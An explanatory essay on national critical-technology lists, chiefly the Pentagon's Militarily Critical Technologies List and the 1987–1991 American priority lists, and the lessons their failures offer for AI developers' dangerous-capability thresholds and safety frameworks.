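# National critical-technology lists and what they teach about thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

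## What technology lists and AI capability thresholds are for

A critical-technology list is an official or semi-official list of technologies that its compilers judge important to a country's security or prosperity. Governments have drawn up such lists since the 1970s, some to restrict exports and some to steer research money. The Pentagon kept a list of militarily critical technologies for about forty years. *A Framework for Identifying Critical Technologies* (2024), a paper from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, records more recent lists announced by the United States, Australia, Japan, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

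Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been writing lists of dangerous things a future model might be able to do, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. The lists pair each capability with precautions the company promises to take. Legislators have begun to require such lists.

Auditors and scholars have had decades to find out what went wrong with the national lists, but the oldest AI lists date only from September 2023. Which lessons from the national lists apply to AI lists, and where might the comparison fail?

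### Three kinds of list

The lists differ most in what happens to a thing once somebody has put it on one.

A priority list guides spending and attention but has no legal effect of its own. The National Academies' *Critical Technologies Reports*, a survey of American lists from around 1990, traced them to a wish to concentrate resources on important areas, and pointed out that calling a technology critical did not commit the government to act on it. The people who asked for the lists often hoped for more. According to *What's Next for Technology Policy?*, Senator Jeff Bingaman insisted in 1989 that the White House science office give Congress a list of technologies deserving federal investment. A later Clinton White House report presented its entries as priorities for federal research and development, but the people who write budgets are free to ignore such priorities.

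A control list has legal force. The seller of a listed item may need an export licence, which is the government's permission to send the item to a particular destination. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the main control list, the Commerce Control List. Many items on it are dual-use, which BIS's *Part 730* defines as having civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. For example, a precision machine tool that can shape both car parts and submarine propellers is dual-use.

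Working out whether a sale needs a licence is close to mechanical. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* gives an imaginary case in which an exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad. The exporter finds the entry that matches the item and reads off the reasons for control, here national security and anti-terrorism. The exporter then checks a chart of countries and reasons, where Chad has a mark under national security but not under anti-terrorism. One mark is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments stops at $5,000, so the exporter goes on to check another. Nobody has yet judged whether this particular item would do harm in Chad, and that happens only later, if at all, when an official reviews an application.

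AI developers' lists consist of capability thresholds, which are described levels of AI ability that trigger set safeguards or decisions. Developers publish them in safety frameworks, policies that name the dangerous capabilities, the thresholds and the responses. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Karnofsky spelled out the underlying promise in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). If a model has capability X, precautions Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they are not.

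In practice, AI capability thresholds usually work in two steps. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), written for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, separates a threshold for a model's abilities from a threshold for the risk that remains after safeguards. A developer can still sell a model that crosses the first threshold if it concludes that the remaining risk is within the second.

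So the developer writes the threshold, runs the test and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The exporter in the Chad example did none of the equivalent things. Law has narrowed this difference only slightly so far. California's Senate Bill 53, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still set the thresholds themselves.

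### The parts of an entry

A hypothetical example shows what a list entry needs before anyone can act on it. A country makes good hand-held thermal cameras. Its firefighters use them to find people in smoke, but its government does not want a hostile neighbour's soldiers to use them to shoot at night.

| Part | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Item | Hand-held thermal camera |
| Reason for listing | Lets soldiers aim in the dark |
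| Parameter | Shows a standing person at more than 2 kilometres |
| Test | The national measurement laboratory points the camera at a heated dummy on a clear night |
| Person who acts | Head of the export licensing office |
| Action | Stops the shipment unless the exporter holds a licence |
| Review date | 1 March each year; the entry lapses unless the minister renews it |

The parameter is the measured value at which a listed technology counts as critical. For example, a thermal camera that shows a person at 500 metres falls below the parameter, so nobody needs a licence for it.

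Real lists have often lacked some of these rows. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of American controls on trade with the Soviet Union, found that no one had clear authority to weigh the military case for an entry against its harm to trade, and that agencies deadlocked. It also found the items too broad. The rules put all computers above certain capabilities in a single class, so a senior official could not find out how much more the military cared about supercomputers than about engineering workstations.

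The same study outlined a review date that would take effect automatically. The West had, on average, kept a technological lead of no more than eight years over the Soviet Union, so a given level of performance would drop off the list eight years after the first commercial shipment of a product that reached it. It would stay on only if every member of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls, voted to relist it.

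The same rows can describe an AI threshold. The item is an ability, and the reason is a threat model, meaning a plausible route from that ability to serious harm. Karnofsky would reserve entries for threats that have a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, and that require precautions hard enough to need planning in advance. If a danger has an easy remedy, the developer can apply it at once and needs no threshold.

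The parameter is harder to specify because help with a weapon has no agreed unit, whereas distance can be measured in kilometres. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can draw on historical failure rates of components, while estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from asking experts.

Developers test models with capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do a specified dangerous task. One design, described in another Frontier Model Forum report, has novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measures how much the model raises their success rate. Such trials are slow and expensive. The first company frameworks relied on much easier tests, such as whether a model could answer questions about biological weapons. Karnofsky defended this for weak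 models, since a model that fails an easy test will surely fail the real task. But passing an easy test doesn't show that a model can do the real task, so Karnofsky wanted each threshold to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, so that designers of cheaper tests would know what they were approximating.

The camera office has a version of this problem too. Its laboratory cannot test every camera on the market, so a clerk might go by the number of pixels on the sensor, which the maker prints on the box. The pixel count is then a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the danger itself. A harmless camera with many pixels and a bad lens will need a licence, while a dangerous one with few pixels and good software will not.

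For AI, the best-known proxy is training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but warns against using it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A developer could therefore increase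 a model's dangerous abilities in that stage without changing the loss.

### Four ways a list can fail

Most criticism of national lists is that they are vague, captured by special interests, out of date or unused. These problems often occur together, but evidence for one is not evidence for another.

A list is vague when a competent reader cannot tell whether a given thing falls under an entry, or what should happen if it does. One sign of vagueness is that the compilers published their criteria but did not explain how they applied them. Another is breadth. The National Academy of Engineering's *Technology Policy and Critical Technologies* (1991) observed that trying to lead in every field on some of the lists would amount to trying to lead in everything. The most direct evidence would be two qualified people classifying the same item differently. Short wording is weak evidence, because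 the detail may be elsewhere. Many headings in the Commerce Control List, for example, only summarize a full description further down the entry. The early AI frameworks mostly had no such detail, and Karnofsky singled out phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance" as leaving testers too much room for interpretation.

A list is captured when parties with a stake in its contents shape it. If being listed may bring money, they try to get items added. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, chose its key technologies in 1987 partly because it thought they needed more emphasis, which the National Academies explained as meaning that their funding might be inadequate. If being listed brings restrictions, sellers try to get their product removed, or the parameter raised until the product falls below it. Officials have interests too. The National Academies found that American defence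 and intelligence agencies could propose any number of items for export control, so they had an incentive to list everything of conceivable use to the other side. The suggested remedy was to make defence officials divide a fixed number of points, perhaps 1,000, among the items they wanted to control.

NNCTA's *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment*, from a one-year American pilot project on how to assess technologies, concludes that past lists were often little more than reflections of stakeholder interests. That is hard to prove. The presence of industry members on a committee is weak evidence, since they may be the only people who know the technology well enough. Stronger evidence would be an entry that changed after a company objected, without any new technical facts, or entries that matched the members' products better than they matched the published criteria.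 An AI developer that writes its own thresholds has a seller's motive and also controls the text, so the evidence to look for is a threshold that is raised or removed shortly before a model would have reached it. Even then, the developer may have had a good reason, so the explanation it gave at the time matters.

Staleness is easier to establish. A list is stale when its entries or parameters no longer match the technology, and showing this takes little more than comparing the list's dates and parameters with what anyone can now buy. Procedure can make a list stale: CoCom needed unanimity to remove an item, so low-end items piled up. In AI, both a threshold and its test can go stale once every new model passes the test.

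Frequent updating also has a drawback, at least for AI. If a developer compares each new model with whatever is already available, the baseline stays current, but a series of models that each add a little risk can together add a lot. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A baseline fixed in, say, 2023 avoids this problem but puts a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals use a later one.

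A list has fallen into disuse when its intended users make their decisions without it. Finding out means asking them, or searching licence files and budgets for traces of the list. US government auditors checked the Pentagon's lists this way and reported in *Defense Technologies* that the lists rarely informed the decisions they were meant for. Later funding for a listed technology is weak evidence that the list was used, because the technology might have been funded anyway. For an AI threshold, the evidence would be what the company did when a model crossed it, which outsiders can seldom check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the shortage of external assessments partly to scarce public information and the lack of a standardised audit.

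### Where the comparison might fail

The basic method of export control is to keep an item from the wrong buyer. A thermal camera does one job, and a licensing office can approve its sale to a fire brigade and refuse its sale to an army. This is much harder with an AI model, because the same model can help with drug discovery and, potentially, with a biological weapon, and a developer may serve both kinds of user through the same product. Developers mostly try to block the dangerous use within the product. Whether the block works is a separate question, which officials who write control lists never had to answer.

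Control lists mainly cover goods that exist and that a laboratory can measure, while AI thresholds are meant to describe abilities before any model has them. Once there is a model to test, the result depends on how hard the testers work to draw the ability out. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a commitment to do this fully.

It is also not entirely clear which national lists AI thresholds should be compared to. An AI threshold resembles an entry on an export-control list because both are supposed to trigger a definite action. But if no law requires the developer to keep the threshold, the developer can drop it about as easily as a budget office can ignore a priority list. The history of export controls is therefore the better guide to setting and updating a threshold, though whether anyone will act on it may be easier to judge from the history of priority lists.

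## The Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies, 1976 to 2016

The Militarily Critical Technologies List fell between a control list and a priority list. Congress ordered the Department of Defense (DoD) to write it and intended the Commerce Department to copy entries from it into the list that binds exporters, but DoD's list was not itself legally binding on exporters. DoD maintained it from 1980 to 2011. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined it in 2006 and again in 2013.

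### The case for controlling know-how

In the early 1950s NATO decided to rely on better weapons rather than match Soviet troop numbers. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) argues that this decision also committed the alliance to keeping its technology from the Soviet bloc. American companies, however, wanted to sell to Communist countries. *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (Overly, 1985) traces the reforms of the 1970s to frustration in business and Congress over delayed or refused export licences.

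In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed a way to serve both aims. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chip maker Texas Instruments. The report mainly argues that the United States should guard the knowledge of how to design and make things more closely than the things themselves. A Soviet buyer of an American machine got one machine, and the task force thought that taking it apart would rarely reveal how to make another. A buyer of know-how could make as many machines as it liked and improve them, and the seller could never take the knowledge back.

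The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by effectiveness. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, along with licences that included a lot of teaching, while trade exhibits ranked lowest. Licensing officials were spending most of their time on product sales, which the task force considered mostly harmless.

It also proposed a rule for deciding how long to protect a lead. If American engineers have slightly improved a process that Soviet engineers also use, the Soviets will probably make the same improvement within a few years, so selling it to them may give away little. If the Americans have found a process that works on a new principle, their rivals may not reach it for a long time, and the government should block its sale.

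The task force therefore called the American control list too long, asked for a drastic cut in CoCom's, and suggested goals such as answering 90 percent of licence requests within ten days. It proposed that committees drawn from government and industry update the controls continuously and define in advance which events should make the government fall back to a weaker position. Its charter had asked it to identify all the technologies to protect, but it did not write that list. It studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, and left the rest to the Pentagon.

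This advice may have been shaped by the interests of the people who gave it. Fogleman and Viator (1990), in *The Critical Technologies Approach*, point out that Bucy had told Congress much the same thing in 1974, before the task force existed. They accuse him of treating the interests of the country and of Texas Instruments as the same, though not of bad faith. Bucy worried that state-owned factories with American know-how could undercut American companies because they had no need to make a profit. An executive at Fairchild, another chip maker, told Congress in 1974 that people with no link to an interested company should write the guidelines. But the subcommittees on airframes and on instruments each consisted of six company executives and one Pentagon official.

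The conclusion came before the study, which is better evidence of capture than the membership is. Still, the military argument was reasonable whoever made it. The Defense Science Board also complained that American companies sold know-how to Communist buyers for large cash payments, and its recommendations would have cost those companies money.

### A short list that grew

The Pentagon's first working list was less than three pages long. According to Fogleman and Viator, DoD asked the armed services to nominate technologies, received 800 nominations and kept 138 whose products were part of existing or planned weapons.

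This version was tested publicly in 1978. Dresser Industries, a Dallas company, wanted to sell the Soviet Union a computer-controlled welder and the technical data for a factory that would make drill bits for oil wells. Pentagon reviewers found that the technology was not on the list and approved the licences quickly, as the task force had hoped a short list would allow. After public criticism, DoD asked Bucy for a second opinion and told him to weigh the broad strategic effect of the sale, which went beyond the department's legal mandate. Bucy advised refusal because deep-well drilling had potential military uses. DoD thought these uses too slight to justify a refusal and recommended a suspension, but President Carter approved both licences. A Senate committee then praised Bucy and criticised DoD for reading national security too narrowly.

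A second case added to the pressure. American companies had helped build a truck factory on the Kama River on the understanding that it would make only civilian trucks, but in 1979 Congress heard that Soviet military units were using its trucks. That September, Congress wrote the task force's approach into the Export Administration Act.

The Act made the Secretary of Defense responsible for a list of militarily critical technologies. The list was to emphasise design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment (the special machine that an otherwise ordinary production line needs), and goods that come with advanced instructions for using or maintaining them. A technology qualified only if the Soviet bloc did not have it and could not get it outside the United States, and if exporting it would permit a significant advance in a Soviet-bloc military system. When the Secretaries of Defense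 and Commerce agreed on an item, Commerce was to add it to its control list.

Officials and members of Congress expected the list to stay short, but the classified version grew to more than 700 pages, with another 10,000 pages of supporting documents. One reason was the definition of "critical" used by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that DoD had hired to develop the list. It covered technology that contributed to the performance, reliability, maintenance or cost of a military system or a related strategic product. Fogleman and Viator read this as including any civilian technology that an adversary lacked and that made some item connected with a military system cheaper. An analyst at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said it was hard to find any technology with no military relevance.

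Adjectives like "significant" and "critical" were part of the problem. According to a critic whom Fogleman and Viator quote, America's allies responded to such words by proposing to add adverbs like "very" and "really" before them.

DoD met its legal deadline of 1 October 1980 by publishing only the table of contents. Most of the detail was secret, and the government kept the right to control technologies that were not on the list. A 243-page unclassified version came out later. The secrecy mattered to scientists as well as companies, because describing certain unclassified research to a foreign colleague could count as an export. By the late 1980s, a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Fogleman and Viator argue that scientists who could not find out what was permitted would hold back from publishing to be safe, though they accept that public clashes between scientists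 and officials had largely ended by 1990.

The Commerce Department judged the list inadequate and refused to base its controls on it. In 1982 GAO reported that Commerce, the State Department and private industry all thought the list too vague to guide daily decisions. It was barely two years old at the time, so its intended users had rejected it for vagueness before it could become outdated.

### How the Pentagon compiled the list

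DoD eventually kept two lists. The Militarily Critical Technologies List covered technologies of near-term concern, and the Developing Science and Technologies List covered those that might matter later. Each had 20 sections, from aeronautics to weapons effects, but in 2006 the first list's biomedical section and the second list's nuclear section were still unwritten.

Each working group was responsible for the same subject on both lists. The Institute for Defense Analyses gave the chairs broad guidance to bring together experts from government, industry and universities and reach a consensus on what was critical. At full strength, the 20 groups had about 500 volunteer members.

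A group started from the previous version of its section, added or removed technologies, and wrote a data sheet for each one. The sheet described the technology and its technical issues, and gave the parameter values at which it became militarily critical. For the thermal camera in the invented entry above, the group would have had to agree on a figure such as 2 kilometres. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reports more than 500 data sheets, including 78 on lasers, optics and sensors but only two on biomedical technologies.

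Choosing the values was the hard part. Officials at DoD and the institute told GAO's auditors in 2006 that it was difficult to say at what point a technology became critical, and that the groups had to interpret the term themselves. One chair gave the group a definition, while others left it to the members' judgement, so two groups could have applied different standards without breaking a rule.

The finished draft went to 20 DoD offices, which were supposed to check that it was complete and accurate. If an office did not reply within 30 days, the programme's staff assumed it agreed.

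### The 2006 audit

The final check mattered because the working groups were unreliable. Some experts took part only informally, and others were too busy to take part at all. For *Defense Technologies*, its 2006 audit, GAO interviewed 19 of the 20 reviewing offices and the chairs of working groups responsible for ten sections. It also examined how the groups had made the last five section updates.

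Eight of the reviewers said they or their organisations lacked the expertise to tell whether the lists were complete or accurate. Five said they received the drafts but did not comment. Two did not know how to interpret "militarily critical". Another was unsure whether to decide if the technologies needed export controls or only to check the parameters. Nobody told the reviewers what had changed since the previous version.

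Only eight reviewers had commented on any of the last five updates. The programme's managers nevertheless told GAO that the process was working well, citing the scarcity of comments as evidence. Under the 30-day rule, an office could produce the same result whether it had checked every parameter or never opened the draft. GAO reached nearly every reviewer, so there is little doubt that the check was weak. The figures depend on the offices' own accounts of themselves, but an office had no obvious reason to pretend that it lacked expertise.

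Many sections were also out of date. DoD aimed to update every section at least once every four years, or about five sections a year. As of April 2006, nine of the main list's 20 sections had not changed since 1996, including those on electronics and information systems, two of the fastest-changing fields. The chair of the electronics group acknowledged that the list still treated microprocessors as critical at levels that Commerce no longer controlled. Almost half the sections of the companion list were more than five years old.

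The list's intended users had mostly found other sources. The Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that advises on export licences, told GAO the list was too broad, out of date and hard to navigate. Commerce did not use it to decide what to control. Army officials complained that it covered components and materials but not specific systems, and a senior Navy official said it was of little value given the time and effort spent on it.

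The Air Force had gone further in 1996, when it told its staff not to use the list to make export decisions or judge how important a technology was. The instruction covered export specialists, intelligence analysts, investigators and public affairs officers, and allowed them to use the list only as a kind of dictionary. One reason the Air Force gave was that the list was out of date, yet DoD last updated the whole list that same year. It isn't clear whether the ban or the update came first. Either way, the Air Force had restricted its use of the list well before the ten-year gap in updates that GAO found, so missed updates can only partly explain why the list fell out of use.

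Some parts of the Pentagon had responded by making their own lists. The industrial policy office had identified more than 1,400 critical technologies, and the Defense Technology Security Administration had a "Top Ten" of emerging ones. The managers of the official list did not reconcile it with the list of 1,400, because the industrial policy office had used a different definition of "critical".

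DoD agreed with all of GAO's recommendations but planned no new action. It said that it had consulted all the relevant users when writing its 2005 action plan, and that the plan covered most of the recommendations. GAO replied that the plan had left out the Commerce Department and the Defense Technology Security Administration, the two most important users for export decisions. The plan had also called for an independent assessment of how DoD updated the lists, but nobody completed one. Instead, an official from the programme carried out an internal review and blamed a shortage of money and a lack of support from senior leaders.

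### More money, then none

DoD then tried to repair the list. In fiscal year 2007 it doubled the programme's budget to $4 million, which managers said was enough to update and maintain the list. The staff added a search engine. In October 2008 the department issued an instruction that shortened the interval between updates from four years to two and required the Defense Technology Security Administration to consult the list when reviewing licences and proposing new controls.

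The instruction also required a method for deciding whether a technology was militarily critical, with objective criteria and repeatable results. This was meant to address the problem that the working-group chairs had described in 2006. Two groups using a repeatable method should reach the same answer about the same technology, whoever their members are. In 2013 a DoD effort to devise a method for vetting critical technologies was still unfinished, and it could not use the list because the list was out of date.

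The working groups updated 15 of the 20 sections in 2009 and only four after that, and DoD never validated or published those four. In 2011 DoD cut the programme's funding to about $1.5 million, starting in fiscal year 2012. It disbanded the working groups, stopped the updates and took the public version of the list off the internet. The restricted version stayed online with a notice that it was for information only.

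Lack of money only partly explains the delays. Managers blamed it, and $1.5 million was clearly too little to revise ten sections a year, but GAO noted that the groups updated no sections in 2011, before the cut took effect. The programme had also fallen behind schedule after 2009, when it still had its full budget. Managers had been relying on everyone to revise every section every two years, whether or not users wanted the result.

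Export officials at Commerce and State told GAO that the list's suspension had not hindered their work. The Defense Technology Security Administration still did not consult the list, despite the 2008 instruction. The agency had 50 engineers who spoke regularly with industry and the armed services, and it considered them a better source on fast-moving technologies than a published reference.

These statements may understate the programme's value. The agency's own technical groups drew on the same pool of experts as the list's working groups, and had in the past borrowed experts from them. What the experts learned while writing the data sheets could therefore have influenced an export decision even if nobody consulted the list. GAO would have missed this influence because it relied largely on interviews about whether officials consulted the list.

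Another objection, from an official in the list's programme, was that relying on informal advice would leave the agency with no record of its decisions to study later and no assurance that it was applying the same criteria each time. This is a good argument for a written list, but a weaker one for this list, because the list's own groups had never shared a definition of "critical".

### The people who did use it

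The strongest evidence that the list had some use comes from DoD's anti-tamper staff, who had nothing to do with export licences. They coordinate work to make weapons hard to take apart and copy, in case an enemy captures one or a foreign buyer resells it. In 2006 they told GAO that they did not use the list directly, but by 2013 they had built it into a software tool that helped managers of weapons programmes decide which technologies needed protection.

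The Defense Security Service, which dealt with industrial espionage, used the list to classify the technologies that foreign agents were trying to obtain. It could then see which categories the agents were targeting and how those categories overlapped. DoD also used the list's categories in a database where weapons programmes recorded their critical technologies, so that two programmes with the same component would be less likely to protect it at different levels.

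For most of this work the list did not need good parameters. The Defense Security Service told GAO that it used the broad descriptions and needed nothing more specific. A licensing official has to know whether a particular laser exceeds the threshold, but an analyst counting attempts to steal lasers only needs everyone to use the same headings.

The anti-tamper staff wanted more specific parameters and complained that some entries were out of date by the time DoD published them. But both they and the Commerce Department pointed out that DoD might have to classify a more detailed list. A precise account of the performance at which a technology becomes militarily important would also be useful to an adversary. If DoD classified the list, though, many of the companies that had to follow it couldn't read it.

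These users had trouble replacing the list when the updates stopped. The Defense Security Service looked at other government lists, found none that suited it and decided to write its own, though it expected this to take time away from other work. Staff at a federally funded research centre kept using the old list to decide which scientific information they could release, and so risked releasing something too new to be on it.

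### A legal duty without a list

The law still required DoD to have a list. The Export Administration Act had lapsed in 2001, but successive presidents used emergency powers to keep its provisions in force, renewing them every year. In July 2015 DoD asked to be released from the requirement. The Commerce Department did not support the request, because DoD would have to repeat it every year and it might complicate the renewal of the Act's other provisions. The president renewed the provisions that August, including the requirement to have a list.

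The DoD Inspector General (2016), the department's internal watchdog, found that DoD had not updated the list since 2011, but its 2008 instruction to use the list was still in force. Anyone who followed the instruction risked using outdated information to decide whether to protect or release a technology. The Inspector General recommended that DoD find out whether other lists already satisfied the law and warn people not to use this one. DoD agreed and said it was cancelling the instruction and would direct export staff to the Commerce Control List and the US Munitions List, the State Department's control list for weapons and military services.

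Officials already preferred those two lists. One advantage was their legal force, which gave companies a reason to object to parameters they thought absurd. When the Pentagon's list had the wrong figure for microprocessors, no company lost a sale because of it, and Commerce could ignore the entry.

The control lists were also improving. From 2013, a reform involving eight government departments and agencies moved thousands of military items, mostly parts and components, from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. Many of these items could then qualify for licence exceptions. The reformers wanted entries to use measurable criteria, such as accuracy, speed or wavelength. The Defense Technology Security Administration came to regard the two control lists as the most current account of militarily critical technologies, which Congress had wanted the Pentagon's list to provide.

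The lists also differed in what prompted a change. A senior Pentagon official told the DoD Inspector General that agencies could discuss a new technology and add it to the Munitions List whenever it became important enough to need their attention and they knew enough about it to justify an entry. The official described the process for the Commerce list as more involved. The Pentagon's own list was instead supposed to change every two years.

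Under a fixed schedule, somebody reviews every section, including those nobody is worried about. But it requires as much staff time for a slow-moving field as for a fast-moving one. It also needs steady funding, and in this case nobody faced consequences when a deadline passed. A review prompted by an event comes with its own deadline. In 2012, DoD updated only the section on space systems, which it did because it owed Congress a report on moving satellite parts from one control list to the other.

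DoD had received at least two proposals for a more responsive process. The 1976 task force wanted its committees to update their advice continuously. In 2010 the programme's managers drafted a plan to let approved contributors revise an entry as soon as they had new information, but they never had enough money to carry it out.

The evidence that updating a list in response to events works better is fairly thin, since it comes mostly from one official's description of the Munitions List, and that description covers only additions. A new weapon technology gives the agencies a reason to meet, but nothing prompts them to meet when an old one becomes harmless, unless an exporter complains or somebody reviews the whole list. Moving those thousands of parts off the Munitions List took a government-wide reform.

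## White House and industry lists of critical technologies, 1987 to 2003

The Pentagon compiled its list of militarily critical technologies to stop the Soviet bloc from catching up. By the late 1980s, many American executives and politicians were more worried about Japan, whose companies had moved unexpectedly fast into microelectronics, robotics and advanced materials. Export controls could do little about a rival that was already ahead. Between 1987 and 1991, government departments, industry groups and a White House panel published lists of technologies they thought the country should prioritize.

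Whether the United States had a high-technology trade deficit in the late 1980s depended on how officials classified products. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-technology industries, which led to a series of councils and commissions. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, point out that for 1985 to 1988, counting by industry gave a deficit of $17 billion, while counting by product gave a surplus of $3.5 billion. The industry count included scales and cash registers because Commerce classified them as office and computing machines. But Japan did lead in some fields. The Pentagon's 1990 plan named five groups of militarily important technologies in which Japanese firms were ahead.

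### Seven lists in four years

The National Academies compared the main lists in 1991.

| List | Who compiled it | Entries | What qualified a technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aerospace Industries Association, 1987 | Trade body of the big aerospace companies | 8, later 11 | Civilian and military uses, wide usefulness, long-term risk, and a need for more emphasis |
| Defense Department, 1989 | The department, on Congress's orders | 22 | Better, more dependable or cheaper conventional weapons |
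| Defense Department, 1990 | The same | 20 | The same, plus use in many weapons and benefit to industry |
| Commerce Department, 1990 | The department | 12 | Large new markets, big gains in productivity or quality, or a basis for further research, by 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1990 | Chief technologists of 11 computer companies | 16 | Needed for future competitive computers |
| Council on Competitiveness, 1991 | Experts from nine industries, with checks by executives, unions and academics | 23 | No explicit criteria |
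| National Critical Technologies Panel, 1991 | 13 people from government and the private sector | 22 | Ten criteria, from national defence to market size |

The organisations that compiled the lists had different aims. Commerce denied that it had picked its 12 technologies for government support, while the Council on Competitiveness wanted such support. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Urged to Spend More for High-Tech R&D* (1991), the council asked the government to shift research money from defence and basic science towards commercial projects. The aerospace association went on to write national development plans for its technologies. For each one, a company led a team that reviewed the industry's "road maps" and then turned them into a plan. By 1991, only rocket propulsion and advanced composites had plans.

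Congress had required the Pentagon to produce its plans so that budget priorities would reflect the need for new defence technology. The 1990 plan sorted its 20 technologies into three levels of priority. A chart in Air Force Magazine's *The Twenty Most Critical Technologies* shows eight of them in the top level, and the plan gave little information about how the levels would affect funding.

The lists overlapped a great deal. Thirteen of the computer companies' 16 technologies also appeared on the Pentagon's list, as did nine of the ten then on the aerospace association's list. The National Academy of Engineering took the overlap as a sign of strong consensus about which broad fields would matter over the next decade, though it also warned that some technologies might just be in fashion. The lists weren't compiled independently, since the White House panel had reviewed the earlier ones and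 commented on how similar they were. Broad headings also make agreement easy, because two committees that disagree about which kind of chip matters can both list "microelectronics".

### The 1991 panel

Congress created the National Critical Technologies Panel in November 1989 and told it to report every two years on no more than 30 technologies. The law described these as "essential" to long-term national security or economic prosperity, but defined neither "critical" nor "essential."

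The first panel had 13 members. The president's science adviser, D. Allan Bromley, appointed nine of them, and one of Bromley's deputies at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took the chair. In March 1991 the panel published 22 technologies, which the National Academies' *Comparison of Technology Lists* reproduces:

| Group | Technologies |
| --- | --- |
| Materials | Materials synthesis and processing; electronic and photonic materials; ceramics; composites; high-performance metals and alloys |
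| Manufacturing | Flexible computer-integrated manufacturing; intelligent processing equipment; micro- and nanofabrication; systems management technologies |
| Information and communications | Software; microelectronics and optoelectronics; high-performance computing and networking; high-definition imaging and displays; sensors and signal processing; data storage and peripherals; computer simulation and modelling |
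| Biotechnology and life sciences | Applied molecular biology; medical technology |
| Aeronautics and surface transportation | Aeronautics; surface transportation technologies |
| Energy and environment | Energy technologies; pollution minimisation, remediation and waste management |

The panel's ten criteria fell into three groups. Four covered the national needs of industrial competitiveness, defence, energy security and quality of life. Three concerned importance, such as whether a technology offered a chance to lead a market. The last three concerned the size and diversity of the market. This group included "vulnerability", which meant that the United States could suffer serious damage if only other countries had the technology. The panel mainly considered technologies that companies could build into products, processes or defence systems within 10 to 15 years.

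It published short definitions of the criteria but refused to rank the technologies, arguing that they depended on one another. It said only that the first three groups in the table were the building blocks for nearly every part of the economy. The technologies do depend on one another, since aircraft design needs simulation and simulation needs fast chips. But a budget office still has to choose between them, and this dependence could have been a reason to fund the chips first.

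The White House then backed away from the list. A spokeswoman said it did not represent a position of the Bush administration, and printed copies carried a disclaimer that the views were "solely those of the National Critical Technologies Panel". This mattered because the list could affect budgets under federal law. The US Code's *Critical technology strategies* required the president to write a multiyear research strategy for each technology he designated as critical. He had to begin with the panel's list when choosing these technologies, but the designation was still up to him.

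### How broad the entries were

In May 1991 the Los Angeles Times column *Meaningless Lists of ‘Critical’ Technologies* compared the entry for software to calling physics a critical science. According to the column, the entry was true but gave nobody a way to set priorities among kinds of software research.

The panel's report described each technology at more length, but people who read the descriptions also found the entries broad. A National Academies group had identified more than a hundred technologies that would matter to the Army and picked nine with the highest expected payoff, such as electric drive and software for managing battles. When it compared the panel's list with its own, it found that most of the panel's entries matched whole fields of research, or major parts of them, rather than individual technologies. "Aeronautics" and "energy technologies" are examples. The group made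 a similar complaint about the Army's list of 13 emerging technologies, which covered more than 70 narrower areas. It said that a list meant to prompt action would have to be as specific as those areas.

The heading "biotechnology" was too broad to settle where federal money should go. Four influential reports of the period called biotechnology critical, mostly with medicine in mind, but Ding and Dafoe note that none of them assessed whether existing federal funding was already enough. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did, and it suggested that Congress consider cutting federal money for basic biomedical research, where private efforts were doing well, and moving it to biotechnology for farming, chemicals and waste management. Both positions are consistent with putting "biotechnology" on a list.

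Acting on a broad designation could do harm. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Japan dominated American imports of some specialised tools, such as grinders for ceramics, but many ordinary machine tools came from several countries. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which were reducing American dependence on Japan.

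### What "critical" could mean

Three years after the panel's first report, Bimber and Popper (1994) sought a more meaningful interpretation of "critical technology" in *What is a Critical Technology?*, a draft paper for the research institute RAND. The 1995 White House report, which RAND co-wrote, tied a technology's importance to that of the larger system it belongs to. A jet engine would be critical because aircraft are. On its own, this criterion excludes little, because aircraft seats would also qualify.

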